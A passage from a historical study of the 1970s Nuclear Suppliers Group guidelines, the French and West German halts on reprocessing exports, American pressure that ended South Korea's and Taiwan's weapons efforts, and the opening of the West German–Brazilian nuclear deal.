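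In April 1975 Foreign Minister Jean Sauvagnargues set out France's conditions for attending the suppliers' meetings. Kissinger gave the French ambassador a written reply on 18 April, which the State Department (1975) cabled to its Paris embassy the next day. He promised that the suppliers would decide only by common agreement, without pressure on any of them. The meetings would be confidential and informal, and no institution would enforce the results. Decisions would not apply to past contracts.

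France cared about past contracts because it was selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Kissinger conceded the point about past contracts only "as a general rule" and added that some situations might need special consideration. Washington could therefore still argue with France in private about both sales.

The promise of common agreement mattered more in the end because it gave every participant a veto. French officials had predicted the result would be the least common denominator. George Vest, who handled the talks for the State Department, answered that this was "the nature of such activities".

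### The quarrel over full-scope safeguards

The seven governments first met in London on 23 April 1975. They quickly agreed that buyers should rule out nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what they bought, protect it physically, and attach the same conditions if they passed it on. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* reported to Kissinger that the only considerable differences were over enrichment and reprocessing. The United States wanted any buyer of such plants to accept full-scope safeguards. France refused, and West Germany generally supported it. The others, whatever their own views, would not agree to stricter conditions than France would accept.

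Canada argued hardest for full-scope safeguards. After India's 1974 nuclear test, it wanted them for all nuclear sales, because facility safeguards would not cover a second plant that the buyer built by itself. By September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour of them and two more that would agree if France did.

The French replied that such a rule was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had chosen not to join the treaty. France had itself refused to sign, and it didn't want non-members to accuse it of ganging up on them. The French instead offered what they called the contamination principle, under which safeguards would follow any material that came out of a supplied plant. They thought this would be "the practical equivalent" of the Canadian proposal.

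It was not equivalent in the case that worried Canada most, where a country with its own uranium and reactor could run a separate line that used no supplied material. In August 1975 Britain suggested a stronger version, in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. The British papers that Stewart quotes also record a tactical hope that the French, once they saw how far contamination could reach, might settle for full-scope safeguards only on buyers of sensitive technology.

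The United States shared Canada's aim but did not back it against France. In a second memorandum with the same title, written before the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal explained why. Washington could probably isolate France and West Germany, but it sold neither of them enough nuclear goods to have much leverage. France did want some favours, including easier Western approval for its reactor sales to the Soviet Union, but the Americans had already promised to be sympathetic to those requests to get France to join the talks. They had also promised not to isolate France, and a confrontation could end the talks.

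Elliott and Lodal expected the agreement to draw considerable criticism because it would still permit the West German sale to Brazil and the French sales to South Korea and Pakistan. They nevertheless called even a limited agreement "a significant accomplishment", because a year earlier the Americans had not known whether France would apply any safeguards at all. Their reasoning holds up fairly well, since rules without France would not have covered French exports and most likely would not have covered West German or Japanese ones either.

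The suppliers completed the guidelines in November 1975. Britain proposed another compromise on full-scope safeguards, but it satisfied nobody, and France agreed only to reconsider the question later. France approved the text at the end of the month. It wanted confirmation that the rules would apply equally to buyers inside and outside the NPT, because it considered any distinction between them discriminatory.

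### The guidelines, paragraph by paragraph

The suppliers kept the guidelines secret for two years. On 11 January 1978, fifteen governments sent them to the IAEA, which published them in February as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The guidelines contain sixteen paragraphs, a trigger list and an annex on physical protection, and they apply to sales to countries without nuclear weapons.

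**Explosives and physical protection.** Under paragraph 2, a supplier should sell a listed item only after the buyer's government has formally ruled out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. A buyer could therefore not argue, as India had, that its explosion was peaceful. Paragraph 3 adds guards and barriers. The strictest level applies to 2 kg or more of plutonium, a quarter of the amount the IAEA counted as enough for a bomb.

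**Safeguards.** Paragraph 4 makes IAEA safeguards a condition of supply for every listed item and allows exceptions only after the suppliers consult each other. It refers to an IAEA paper, GOV/1621, for the duration and coverage of safeguards. This reference addressed the old problem of safeguards lapsing when a contract expired. Paragraph 4 does not require full-scope safeguards, but paragraph 5 leaves the question open by committing suppliers to reconsider their common requirements "whenever appropriate".

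**Copied plants.** Under paragraph 6, a country that buys an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or major critical components or technology for one, must accept safeguards on other plants "of the same type" that it builds later. A supplier would struggle to prove that a later plant used its designs, because the buyer's government could say that its own engineers designed it. The guidelines therefore treat every plant of the same type as a copy for at least twenty years, and the buyer cannot rebut this.

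Suppose a country buys a gas centrifuge plant that starts up in 1980, and the two governments agree that for twenty years any similar plant the country builds will be presumed to use the transferred technology. If the country opens another centrifuge plant in 1995, it must admit inspectors, even if it developed the design itself. If the second plant opens in 2005, the automatic presumption no longer applies. The supplier can still identify the plant as using transferred technology, but it must consult the buyer. Safeguards on the 1995 plant continue after the twenty years end.

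The guidelines define "type" by physical or chemical process. Gas centrifuge plants are one type and nozzle plants another, so the buyer in this example could build a nozzle plant without triggering the presumption. All reprocessing plants that use solvent extraction count as one type. Since nearly everyone used that method, a country that bought one reprocessing plant in effect agreed to inspection of all its later ones.

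This was as close to full-scope safeguards as France would go, and it improved on the Zangger Committee's rules. But it left out reactors. India was building copies of a Canadian power reactor, and paragraph 6 would not have put them under inspection. The paragraph also relied on a promise the buyer made at the time of sale, so it did not bind a country that obtained designs without a sale.

Under paragraph 7, suppliers should "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable material. If they do sell enrichment or reprocessing plants or technology, they should encourage the buyer to accept a plant with the supplier or other countries as partners instead of a national one.

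**The enrichment limit.** Under paragraph 8, the buyer of an enrichment plant agrees not to use it, or any other plant based on the same technology, to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. The limit would not prevent a buyer from secretly reconfiguring the plant, but any uranium enriched above that level without consent would be evidence of a breach, whatever purpose its government gave.

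**Weapons-usable material.** Under paragraph 9, suppliers should "endeavour", where appropriate and practicable, to include contract terms that make the reprocessing, storage and use of weapons-usable material subject to agreement between supplier and buyer.

**Retransfer.** Paragraph 10 lets a buyer pass on an ordinary listed item, such as a reactor vessel, if the new recipient gives the same assurances that the original supplier required. The original supplier must also consent to any retransfer of sensitive plants, their critical components and technology, heavy water, or weapons-usable material. This rule extends to sensitive plants and critical components derived from the supplied ones, so a buyer cannot copy an enrichment plant and sell the copy without the supplier's approval.

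**Plant design.** Under paragraph 13, suppliers should encourage manufacturers to design sensitive equipment so that it is easier to inspect. A designer could provide places for seals and cameras, or arrange the pipes so that inspectors can measure everything that flows through them. These features cost much less to include before construction than to add afterwards. The clause addresses the weakness that the IAEA admitted in inspecting reprocessing and enrichment plants, but it does not bind manufacturers.

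**Consultation and cut-off.** Paragraph 14 covers suspected breaches, particularly a nuclear explosion or the violation or illegal termination of safeguards. Suppliers should consult promptly to establish what happened, and until they finish, none should act in a way that could undermine measures the others might take. This would presumably rule out replacing a supplier that has just suspended sales. The suppliers should then agree on a response, which "could include" ending nuclear sales. Because the cut-off is not automatic, a buyer could reasonably hope that the suppliers would fail to agree on one.

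Paragraph 16 requires unanimous consent for any change to the guidelines, so France could keep full-scope safeguards out for as long as it wished.

The American proposals of 1974 and 1975 fared unevenly in the final text:

| American proposal | Published guideline |
|---|---|
| Full-scope safeguards for buyers of enrichment or reprocessing plants | Safeguards on the supplied plant and on others of the same type |
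| Multinational ownership of such plants, with the supplier involved in management | Suppliers "should encourage" it |
| No enrichment to weapons grade without the supplier's written consent | No enrichment above 20% without consent |
| Agreement between supplier and buyer on where to reprocess and store material | Suppliers "should endeavour" to include such terms |
| Stringent conditions on sensitive sales to unstable regions | Suppliers consult on such cases "as each deems appropriate" |

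The conditions kept unchanged from the American proposal mostly concern what a buyer must promise. The Americans also wanted to limit what a supplier could sell, or to whom, but the guidelines only encourage such limits. The enrichment limit is an exception and is stricter than the Americans proposed.

### Weak points in the text

Each government wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to follow the guidelines when considering exports, but the guidelines were not a treaty, and no government made a binding promise to the others. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum of the National Security Council* described them early in 1976 as common policies at the political level. A supplier that broke the guidelines would face complaints from the other suppliers, but no court or penalty.

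The text never defines "restraint." A government could refuse every enrichment sale or sell a complete plant after long thought, and call either decision restraint. The vagueness was necessary to have France and West Germany in the group. Vest told Kissinger that the text nevertheless put both countries on record as restricting access to sensitive technology. The clause gave Washington something to quote in later arguments, but perhaps could do no more than that.

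The definition of technology is also narrow. It covers "technical data in physical form" that the supplying country itself designates as important to a sensitive plant. Drawings and manuals would qualify, but an engineer's unwritten knowledge would not. The definition also excludes data in published books and periodicals, and anything already released internationally without restrictions. This exclusion makes sense because a supplier cannot attach conditions to information that is already public, but it means that the controls cover less each time someone publishes a design. Paragraph 15 calls for prudence in technology transfers that fall outside paragraph 6, but it adds no test that an official could apply.

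The trigger list adds controls on know-how to the Zangger Committee's list, but it still covers only equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. For centrifuges, it names complete assemblies, not individual parts. It omits dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also serve a weapons programme. The suppliers knew about this problem and called it the "grey area". Stewart quotes a British official who said that treating every such export as suspect would seriously penalise British trade, but that accepting any reasonable explanation would let some goods go to weapons programmes. The group discussed grey-area goods between 1975 and 1977 without agreeing on any controls.

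Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each sent the IAEA an extra letter with the guidelines, saying they did not yet have the laws and regulations to apply the technology rules fully. They promised to do so once such laws were in force, but gave no date. Until then, a firm in one of these countries might legally sell drawings that its government had agreed to control.

Other letters show how far the suppliers still disagreed. Italy declared that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under Article IV of the NPT, the promise of peaceful nuclear trade. Czechoslovakia and Poland went beyond the guidelines and said they would sell listed items only to countries with full-scope safeguards, which made the export policies of these two Soviet-bloc countries among the strictest on paper in January 1978. The Soviet Union called full-scope safeguards "a necessary condition" for effective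 control and promised to keep seeking agreement on them.

Vest, an American official, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier supply agreements, but he acknowledged that they would not stop a country from developing weapons technology by itself. Stewart, writing with hindsight, is harsher. He calls the group of the 1970s an "incomplete regime" that left known problems unaddressed, and says it became functional only in the 1990s. The two views are compatible, because the guidelines improved the terms of open sales, the problem India had posed, but did much less about buyers who avoided open sales.

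### France and West Germany stop new reprocessing sales

The suppliers' next step came outside the guidelines, when France accepted a tighter limit on its own exports than it had been willing to write into common rules. Early in 1976, Elliott and Marcum reported that France had apparently decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology and to cancel its planned sale to South Korea. They gave the suppliers' talks some of the credit for making both France and West Germany more sensitive to the danger. In December 1976 the French government announced that it would authorise no more exports of reprocessing plants until further notice.

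West Germany took longer. At a suppliers' meeting in June 1976, the United States asked for a "long term and stable regime of restraint" on sensitive exports. According to the archive summary of *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'* (Vest, 1976), the French supported a moratorium but the West Germans were uncomfortable, partly because it might affect their contract with Brazil. In June 1977, West Germany announced that it too would halt reprocessing exports, but it kept the Brazilian contract in force.

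Both decisions covered only new reprocessing sales. They did not by themselves cancel France's sale to Pakistan or West Germany's to Brazil, and either government could have reversed its policy later without consulting anyone. Even so, the decisions gave "restraint" a practical meaning that the guidelines had not, because after mid-1977 the two most likely Western sellers of reprocessing plants were out of the market.

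It is hard to say how much of this was due to the suppliers' meetings, because the United States was also pressing both governments directly about particular sales. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, describes France and West Germany as pursuing their own commercial and strategic interests through nuclear assistance. Governments with such interests would not give up sales just because their diplomats had attended confidential meetings. But each would lose less by giving them up if it expected the other to do the same, and the meetings probably helped create that expectation.

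### Carter and the fuel cycle evaluation

The group grew to fifteen members while its main dispute continued. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976, and Switzerland followed in the spring of 1977. In November 1976 Britain again proposed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. According to *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023), the Americans could not agree to anything because Ford had just lost the election and they had to wait for the Carter administration.

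Carter's officials reversed Kissinger's approach and lobbied openly for full-scope safeguards. At the seventh meeting, in April 1977, Britain and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft to add them to the guidelines. Most delegations supported it but France did not, according to an archive summary of the British record, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*. The National Security Archive says West Germany also opposed it. The suppliers failed to agree on changes for the third meeting in a row.

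Carter's main concern was reprocessing. On 7 April 1977 he announced that the United States would give up commercial reprocessing at home, and he opposed it abroad. His administration argued that uranium was plentiful enough for reactor operators to use fuel once and then store it. Other governments had planned their energy policies around plutonium and did not believe that argument. The administration therefore proposed a joint technical study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, and brought the idea to the suppliers at the April meeting.

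The study was to examine how governments could guarantee fuel supplies, use uranium more efficiently, and store used fuel for short or long periods. It would also look at future reactors, especially fuels that could not easily be used in weapons. The Americans hoped the results would weaken the case for reprocessing. If customers could count on fuel supplies and had somewhere to store their used fuel, they would have less reason to separate plutonium.

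The evaluation ran from October 1977 to February 1980 and did not give the Americans the result they wanted. According to Stewart, it showed that there were no "technical fixes" for proliferation, since no choice of reactor or fuel would remove the political problem, and it did not show that reprocessing was useless. While it ran, it gave governments a reason to postpone the dispute over full-scope safeguards. Joseph Nye, who was responsible for non-proliferation in Carter's State Department, later told Stewart that the evaluation had in effect shelved the question.

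### The charge of a cartel

Many countries that bought nuclear technology saw the suppliers as a club of rich states that wanted to keep it for themselves. The suppliers met in secret, which strengthened this suspicion. The group's work leaked to the press from 1975 onwards, so other governments knew that their suppliers were meeting to set conditions, but not what the conditions were. Some members, including the Netherlands and Sweden, were also uneasy about the secrecy.

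The suppliers could answer part of the charge, because an ordinary cartel restricts supply to raise prices, and the guidelines neither fix prices nor divide up customers. In their letters to the IAEA, the governments said they aimed to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition", so that no supplier could win a contract by offering weaker inspection. A working group also agreed in December 1975 that suppliers should not use their right of consent for commercial advantage, according to *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023).

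The rest of the charge is harder to dismiss, because several suppliers sold enriched uranium or reprocessing services, and "restraint" in exporting the plants protected them from new competitors, whatever their motives. NPT members had an additional grievance. They had joined the treaty partly for the promise in Article IV, and now suppliers that included France, a non-member, had agreed to withhold technology from them too. France had insisted on treating members and non-members equally, so joining the treaty gave a country no better access.

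The published guidelines also applied only to sales to countries without nuclear weapons. West Germany, with some Japanese and Canadian support, had tried to extend them to sales to nuclear-weapon states. Stewart attributes the narrower scope to the interests of the weapon states. One of Britain's stated objectives in 1975 was that the guidelines should not affect its status as a nuclear-weapon state.

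Wider membership might have softened the complaint. In June 1975, France asked for a group of 27 countries, but Kissinger's draft reply listed the complications and advised against it, according to the archive summary of Enders (1975), *Memorandum from Thomas O. Enders to the Secretary, 'Draft Letter to Sauvagnargues'*. That November, the suppliers discussed admitting customer countries, possibly even India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. A group that worked by consensus could hardly have agreed on conditions for India with India as a member.

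### Why the group stopped meeting

By 1977 most members wanted to publish the guidelines. Firms needed to know the rules to follow them, and publication would show that the group was not a secret cartel. The State Department hesitated because the text lacked full-scope safeguards, and publishing it would draw attention to the omission. At their meeting on 20 and 21 September 1977, the suppliers agreed to send the guidelines to the IAEA.

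Publication also gave France an argument for ending the meetings. French officials said that the group had achieved its objectives and that meeting again would make developing countries suspect the suppliers of planning to tighten the rules they had just published. Nye had foreseen that France might use publication in this way. France also had its own reason to avoid new meetings, since at each one it would have had to defend its position on full-scope safeguards against a large majority.

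Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue meeting. But the Americans thought they had pushed France as far as they could, and hoped the fuel cycle evaluation would first produce some agreement on reprocessing. Officials also wanted to wait until after the 1980 NPT review conference, where nuclear export controls would be a sensitive subject. After 1980 the suppliers still did not meet.

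The group could have kept meeting despite France's refusal to accept a full-scope rule, and worked on less divisive matters such as exchanging intelligence about suspicious buyers or drawing up a list of dual-use goods. Stewart blames the halt on both France's refusal and the other members' deliberate decision to pause everything over one unresolved issue. The full group next met in March 1991, and it made full-scope safeguards a common condition of supply in 1992, the year France joined the NPT. During the years without meetings, a government that wanted the other suppliers to control an additional item had to approach them one by one or work through the Zangger Committee.

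## South Korea and Taiwan: programmes stopped by pressure on allies

Washington dealt with suppliers and buyers one at a time before the London guidelines existed. In January 1976 South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant under American and Canadian pressure. Between 1973 and 1988 Taiwan promised several times, mostly at American insistence, to give up work that could lead to a bomb. Both governments relied on the United States for their defence, so it is not clear how much export controls contributed to these decisions.

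### Park's programme and the French contract

President Park Chung-hee, a general who had ruled South Korea since the early 1960s, doubted that the United States would keep defending his country. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents, cites research that traces his interest in a bomb to early 1970. The Nixon administration had just decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in South Korea. Park then began a secret weapons effort called the 890 Project.

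The project needed plutonium, but a 1956 agreement barred South Korea from reprocessing American-supplied fuel without American consent. Park's officials therefore looked for other suppliers. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes a plan to buy heavy-water power reactors and an NRX research reactor from Canada, and reprocessing technology from the French firm Saint-Gobain. NRX was the model for India's CIRUS reactor.

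According to Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, South Korea first approached two American companies and a Japanese one about reprocessing, in January 1972. American opposition ended this effort, and South Korea turned to France in May. Burr dates the French agreement to before India's 1974 test, but Choi and Lee, who used Korean archives, found only a non-binding memorandum of October 1974 and a contract of 12 April 1975. If they are right, the contract came six days before Kissinger promised France that the suppliers' decisions would not apply to past contracts.

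South Korean officials described the plant as a small facility for study and training. In October 1975 Robert Ingersoll, Kissinger's deputy, told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation. That is two and a half significant quantities by the IAEA's measure. The ambassador, who had just argued that the plant was too small to matter, conceded that the point was "devastating".

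The attempt to buy the plant helped expose the programme. A French diplomat confirmed the negotiations to American officials in November 1974. That month, Kissinger's aides reported that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered atomic bombs to be ready by 1977. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, with discovering the secret programme in early 1975. American estimates of when South Korea could have a weapon ranged from 1980 to a decade away.

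### How Canada and the United States pressed Seoul

Canada had the most leverage at first, because South Korea wanted its CANDU power reactors. Canada declined to sell the research reactor and made ratification of the NPT a condition of the power reactor sale. South Korea ratified the treaty in the spring of 1975. Jang, in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, finds that by early March, before the United States applied meaningful pressure, the South Korean government had already agreed to ratify. Canada also insisted on a say over whether fuel from its reactors could be reprocessed. By the summer, its ambassador was warning that the sale might collapse if Seoul could not explain the French plant, according to a cable in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, concluded that with Canada taking the lead, it was time to demand that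 Seoul cancel the plant.

The United States began with its own contracts, getting South Korea to accept that Washington had a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-built reactors. This reduced the fuel that the French plant could lawfully process. Washington then turned to a loan that South Korea was awaiting from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, for its second American-built power reactor, Kori II. In July 1975, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* described draft instructions to tell Seoul that its reprocessing plans could jeopardise the loan. Congress was already treating cancellation of those plans as a condition for it. A later memorandum by Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, put the credits at stake at $249 million.

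South Korea refused in September and again in October. Its officials pointed out that Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France, and resented the difference in treatment. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone that separates the two Koreas. Lodal and Elliott had warned that the whole region would see a South Korean plant as a sign of a weapons programme, and that North Korea would press its allies for the same capability. Washington did not want a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, and when a South Korean official offered IAEA safeguards and access for American inspectors, Myron Kratzer of the State Department answered that inspection was not the main issue.

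In November Habib and Lord judged that South Korea was partly bluffing and recommended stronger pressure, with French and Canadian help. Kissinger agreed on 2 December. Later that month Seoul asked for "concrete information" about the nuclear aid it would get if it cancelled the French contract. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), Washington would send experts only after South Korea had made the decision. In January 1976 South Korea cancelled the contract and signed its agreement with Canada. Released South Korean files reported by The Korea Times (2008) show that the United States and Canada had worked closely together, with American officials telling Seoul that it could have the Canadian reactor if it dropped the French plant.

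The United States had to be more careful in using its security commitment as pressure, because doubts about that commitment had started the programme. In June 1975 Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. Choi and Lee, summarising earlier research, write that President Ford assured him that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says that the United States also threatened, particularly after 1975, to rupture the alliance if South Korea persisted.

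### What France wanted for giving up the sale

France's stated conditions for accepting the cancellation of its reprocessing sale to South Korea were modest. During the suppliers' talks in 1975, Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the IAEA's Board, told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object to cancellation if someone reimbursed Saint-Gobain for its termination costs. The Americans also had to show that they weren't trying to take French business. The State Department told its embassy in Seoul by telegram that Washington did not want to exclude France from selling South Korea reactors or fuel fabrication.

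President Giscard d'Estaing also wanted South Korea, rather than France, to cancel the contract. If he broke it under American pressure, he would face opposition from the Gaullists in his government, who saw nuclear exports as part of French independence. The French atomic energy commission, which had negotiated the deal, still wanted to go ahead.

Choi and Lee argue that progress on a larger bargain also helped turn Giscard against the Korean sale. In October and November 1975, France pressed Washington for ballistic missile technology and a powerful American computer, the CDC 7600. The timing fits their argument, but France had been asking for missile help since 1973, before the Americans knew about the Korean plant, so it may have wanted the aid regardless. The compensation for Saint-Gobain is better documented as a condition specific to this sale.

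France then delayed. Between 10 and 12 December 1975, Saint-Gobain's representatives told a South Korean official that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted the plant's peaceful purpose. New assurances from Seoul did not change his mind. Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up when it realised that France would not deliver. This is probably part of the explanation, but American pressure peaked in the same weeks, and they cite no document that separates the two effects. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had together delivered a "knockout blow".

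A 1978 CIA study, which the Nautilus Institute discusses, found that Park suspended the weapons programme only in December 1976, eleven months after he gave up the French plant.

### Taiwan's reactor and its first promises

Taiwan already had the kind of reactor that Canada refused to sell to South Korea. Canada had supplied the Taiwan Research Reactor, the same model as CIRUS, to the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER). In 1972, American intelligence estimated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year (Burr, 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). The analysts thought Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb but doubted that it would test or stockpile weapons.

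Taiwan was also assembling the rest of the fuel cycle. According to the researchers David Albright and Corey Gay, as summarised by the Taipei Times (1999), its work on fuel, reprocessing and plutonium chemistry dates to 1969. It obtained equipment from France, Germany, the United States and other countries, and bought about 100 tonnes of uranium from South Africa between 1972 and 1974.

In October 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan had asked Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. They sent a team of experts, and Taiwan's foreign minister told them that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea, but William Gleysteen, the second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy, would not guarantee that it had.

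In mid-1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was in new negotiations for a reprocessing plant, and the head of IAEA safeguards, Rudolph Rometsch, found signs of secret reprocessing work at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER). In September US Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. Taiwan's government promised in writing to stop all activities "relating to reprocessing", and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave Unger the same assurance in person. The cabinet then announced that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons (Taipei Times, 2007).

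By January 1977 INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. An American team inspected the institute that month. Soon afterwards someone, most likely an IAEA inspector, told Washington that the reactor's used-fuel pond had an exit that safeguards did not cover. Fuel could have been removed through it without the agency's knowledge. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) describes an attempt to use the fuel elsewhere. Burr's account of the cable is more cautious, since inspectors had found deceptive practices but no diversion.

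The United States now asked for much more than a promise. In March it told Taiwan to:

- place all present and future nuclear plants and material under its nuclear agreement with the United States;
- end work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water;
- suspend the research reactor and send all its plutonium to the United States;
- avoid any activity that, after consultation, the United States judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

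Chiang accepted in April. Taiwan ended the Dutch deal, shut down the reactor and closed INER's "hot laboratory", which could have produced small quantities of plutonium. The official reason for the reactor's shutdown was routine maintenance, and only a few people at the institute knew that this was a cover story.

When Taiwan asked to restart the reactor, the State Department set its terms in a cable of December 1977. They included "unlimited access" for Americans to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, a right that the IAEA's own inspectors did not have. In 1978 an American team used this access to visit the Chungshan Institute, which had military links, and left suspecting a secret enrichment programme. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He nevertheless gave a further written assurance,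 which now also covered enrichment and heavy water. At about that time, American intelligence officials told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they had no evidence of a weapons programme, so the team's suspicion may have gone beyond the evidence.

### The second stop, in 1988

Taiwan's government wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months of deciding to, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). Washington and Beijing would presumably have had too little time to stop it. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research and an informant for American intelligence, told the United States how far the work had gone.

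In January 1988 the Americans brought Chang and his family out of Taiwan because they feared that his government would identify him as the source. American officials then visited INER and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling intensely radioactive material by remote control. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium in it, but the hot cell violated the earlier understandings. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the research reactor. It also required the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to sign another renunciation of nuclear weapons research.

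### Export rules or American protection?

The formal export rules would have allowed the Korean sale. In September 1975 the IAEA's Board approved a safeguards agreement for the French plant. The London guidelines, which the suppliers completed two months later, called only for "restraint". Even a requirement for full-scope safeguards would not have blocked the plant, because South Korea already had to accept them as a party to the NPT.

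France gave way on this one contract before there was a settled rule to follow, and about a year before it halted reprocessing exports generally. Washington was also selective. Its talking points for a meeting with the French ambassador, published by the National Security Archive, explain why it would press for cancellation in Korea despite France's similar sale to Pakistan. They cite evidence of a covert Korean programme and the danger of proliferation on the peninsula.

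Taiwan's Dutch deal is an even clearer case of pressure on an ally. The Netherlands had joined the suppliers' group in 1976, but it was Taipei that ended the deal, after an American demand. In 1988 the problem was a facility already in Taiwan, and refusing another sale would not have removed it.

This evidence suggests that the programmes stopped because South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States. Burr argues that the United States could send inspection teams to Taiwan because it was the island's "strategic protector", but lacked the power to redirect the Indian and Pakistani programmes. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Burr (2007) saw little in the Taiwan case to suggest quick success with Iran. He also points out that Taiwan's authoritarian leaders could give way without regard to public opinion, which was also true of Park in South Korea.

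But dependence on the United States cannot fully explain why the programmes stopped, since both countries already depended on it when they started them. They started them partly because they feared losing American protection, so a threat to withdraw it could have strengthened the case for a bomb. The American embassy in Taipei saw this risk in January 1979, when Washington had just switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing and was ending its defence treaty with Taiwan. A senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium, against strong opposition, that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons and did not have to keep its promise strictly. American inspectors found INER highly cooperative that May, but the hot cell of 1988 suggests that this view persisted.

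The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Choi and Lee summarise, makes an economic version of the dependence argument. She argues that South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes because they depended on trade in a world market led by the United States and could not risk losing access to it. That would help explain why American influence over Taiwan outlasted the defence treaty. It explains less well why the two governments started their programmes, or why they gave way when they did.

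Control over supply helped mainly by limiting South Korea's alternatives. Habib and Lord's memorandum reflected a fear that Seoul would go ahead with the French plant and also buy its reactors from France. Had France agreed, the Canadian reactors and the American loan would have given Washington much less leverage. The pressure worked because the American, Canadian and French governments agreed on how to treat a single customer, and Washington could organise that agreement because it was South Korea's protector.

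The two cases suggest five conditions that can be checked in other countries:

| Condition | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| The government still needs something from abroad to make weapons material | Yes: a reprocessing plant and a suitable reactor | In the 1970s, a reprocessing plant; much less by 1988 |
| The likely sellers refuse, or someone can persuade them to | Canada early, France by December 1975 | Not fully tested; Taipei ended the Dutch deal itself |
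| Outsiders find out before the country has plutonium for a bomb | Yes, by late 1974 | Yes, as far as is known |
| One protector is hard to replace and willing to use its influence | Yes | Yes, even after the defence treaty ended |
| That protector can keep checking after the first promise | Yes, through its embassy and the CIA | Yes, through inspection teams and an informant |

South Korea and Taiwan both relied on American protection in the same period, so their cases alone cannot establish which of the five conditions were necessary. Taiwan's case in 1988 suggests that dependence on foreign supplies was not necessary, provided that intelligence and protection were strong enough. India before its 1974 test is a useful comparison because it met none of the five conditions. It already had a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and it could turn to other sellers. Its suppliers learned late of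 its interest in a bomb and could not inspect the CIRUS reactor, and it had no American guarantee to lose.

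## Brazil, Argentina and South Africa: enrichment built at home

Brazil, Argentina and South Africa relied on American protection much less than South Korea and Taiwan did, and none of them joined the NPT before the 1990s. Each built an enrichment plant that the IAEA could not inspect. Suppliers had refused them enriched fuel or the enrichment technology they wanted, so their histories are a good test of the complaint that refusals push buyers to build for themselves.

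### The West German–Brazilian agreement

Brazil ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse in 1971, with a promise of American enriched fuel. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, expecting its enrichment plants to run short of capacity, stopped signing new contracts and made existing ones for 45 foreign reactors conditional. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute that has published Brazilian documents on the episode, this convinced Brazilian officials that they needed their own enrichment plant. Brazil had been interested in enrichment since the early 1950s, when Admiral Álvaro Alberto, the head of its research council, bought experimental centrifuges in West Germany. American authorities held them up, and they reached Brazil only in 1956.

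On 27 June 1975 Brazil and West Germany signed an agreement covering almost everything a nuclear industry needs. West German firms would build eight power reactors over fifteen years, supply enrichment and reprocessing plants, and train Brazilian staff. *From Bonn with love*, Bandarra's study based on German and Brazilian archives, puts the agreement's value at about 12 billion marks, making it the largest single export order in German history.

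Bandarra finds that West Germany's motives for the deal were mainly domestic and commercial. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had taken office in 1974, after a spy scandal and during an economic crisis, and his government expected the deal to create more than 100,000 jobs. The reactor builder Kraftwerk Union wanted a foothold in a market that General Electric and Westinghouse dominated. The deal would also give West Germany access to Brazilian uranium.

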